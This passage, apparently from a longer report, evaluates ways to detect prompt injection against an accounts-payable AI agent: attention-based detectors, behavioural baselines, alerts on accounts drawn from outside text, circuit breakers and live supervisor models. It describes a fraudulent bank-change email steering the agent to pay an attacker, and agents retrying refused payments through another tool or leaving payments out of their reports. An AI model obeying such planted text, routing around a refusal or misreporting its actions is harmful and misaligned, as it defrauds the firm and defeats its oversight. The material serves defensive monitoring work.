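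| Method | What it examines | Attacks caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Guard | Suspicious text | 51.3% | 37.4% |
| LLM Detector | Suspicious text | 60.0% | 40.3% |
| MCIP | The agent's behaviour | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| MindGuard | Attention to tool descriptions | 81.3% | 11.7% |
| TracLLM | Effects of altering the context | 90.0% | 12.9% |
| AttnLocate | Attention to each token | 92.7% | 5.6% |

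A false alarm rate of 6.7% is still high for an accounts department. If one payment in 1,000 follows an attacker's instruction, 1,000 payments would produce about 67 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. A department making 200 payments a day would get about 13 false alarms daily.

The method also misses more attacks in long contexts. It caught 97.2% of attacks when the context had at most 256 tokens, but 85.7% when it had more than 2,048, and a working agent's context is often far longer than that. The method is also less accurate on models it wasn't trained on. On Microsoft's Phi-4, its score for separating attacks from harmless calls (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.944 after training on that model and 0.859 after training only on a Qwen model.

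Gao and colleagues don't report how much time or memory AttnLocate adds. It makes no extra calls to a language model, so it should take less computation than repeatedly altering the context. But the raw data can be large. In a model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer, a 20-token call has 320 million attention weights over a 10,000-token context, although the software can average them as it computes them. AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it unless the provider offers it. The tests used only small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

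The results from both test sets may not apply to the bank-account email. The attacks in those sets were instructions, and a plain statement that the supplier has changed banks may leave a different pattern. AttnLocate also compares the source's authority with what the whole call requires. But a payment needs the amount from the supplier's invoice and the account number from the register, so the firm would want a separate rule for each argument.

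Attribution methods are also hard to score fairly because, as Wang and colleagues point out, one run can have several defensible maps of what depended on what. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a passage counts as a cause if the agent would have acted the same way without it. For now, the firm would do best to use these methods to shortlist passages and then check those passages with a removal test.

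### Baselines and unusual behaviour

The firm can use replays to explain an incident afterwards, but it also wants to notice one in time to stop the payment. A common approach is to record the agent's normal activity as a *baseline* and raise an alert when its activity differs. The baseline might cover the number of tool calls per task, the usual order of tools and the typical size of a payment. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security notes that those agents are already running during that month.

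Thirty days may also be too short for accounts payable, where work follows monthly and quarterly cycles. The data would include only one month-end and possibly no quarter-end, so it wouldn't show how much month-ends vary. If the agent pays a fraudster during that time and nobody notices, the payment becomes part of the baseline. After a model update, the firm may have to collect the data again.

A deeper problem is that an agent's normal behaviour depends on what it reads, so unusual activity is an unreliable sign of unauthorised activity. If a supplier sends 40 corrected invoices in one morning, the agent will make far more tool calls than usual, all of them legitimate. The guidance gives a similar example, in which an AI coding tool that starts many processes looks suspicious to an older detection system that is working as designed. The payment to the fraudster, however, looks ordinary,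 because the agent searches the mailbox, reads the register and appears to pay a known supplier the amount on a real invoice.

### Alerts on specific conditions

The firm could instead raise an alert when a payment goes to an account that isn't in the register and first appeared in an outsider's text. Like the earlier rule that blocks payments based on where their data came from, this alert uses the data's origin, but a firm that can't label all its data can still apply a rough version. An account number is an exact string of digits, so ordinary software can search the run's log for its first appearance, ignoring spaces.

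Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 payments go to a new account, and that ten of those 100 are fraudulent. An alert for unusual behaviour flags 2% of legitimate payments and three of the ten frauds. With these invented figures, the two alerts compare like this:

| | Unusual behaviour | New account from outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 200 | 90 |
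| Share of alerts that are frauds | 1.5% | 10% |

The second alert also gives the clerk a definite next step: phoning the supplier about the account. After an alert that the agent made 14 tool calls instead of the usual six, the clerk still has to work out what might be wrong.

To cover other known risks, the firm could flag any run in which the agent edits a supplier's entry and then pays that supplier, or retries a refused payment through another tool. It could also check the agent's report to the user against the log and flag any payments the report leaves out. The agencies recommend a broader version of this check, which looks for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour.

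These alerts catch only what somebody has thought to look for. The account alert would miss a forged invoice that raised the amount but kept the right account. It would also miss a false number that was already in the register, or one saved in the agent's memory, unless the memory recorded where the number came from. A baseline can catch some problems that nobody predicted, such as an agent stuck in a loop that makes thousands of searches, so it is worth having both. A payment that meets a specific condition can be held until someone has checked it, while a person should usually look at an unusual pattern before anything is stopped.

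An agent can finish a payment before anyone reads an alert. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends automatic circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. But if the threshold is based only on how busy the agent is, the circuit breaker could stop the firm's payments on the busiest day of the month.

A second model could watch the agent and judge each payment in context, but a model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it proceed or, once per run, replace it. Some runs would have succeeded without intervention, but the supervisor didn't know which, and each intervention deducted five points from its score. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished failures but was the worst live supervisor, scoring 14.5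 points lower in the live task on the same runs. One of the two best supervisors was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model. The agents in these runs had made honest mistakes in a simulated shop, so a firm that wants a model to stop fraudulent payments would need to test it on unfinished runs, some with fraudulent emails and plenty without.
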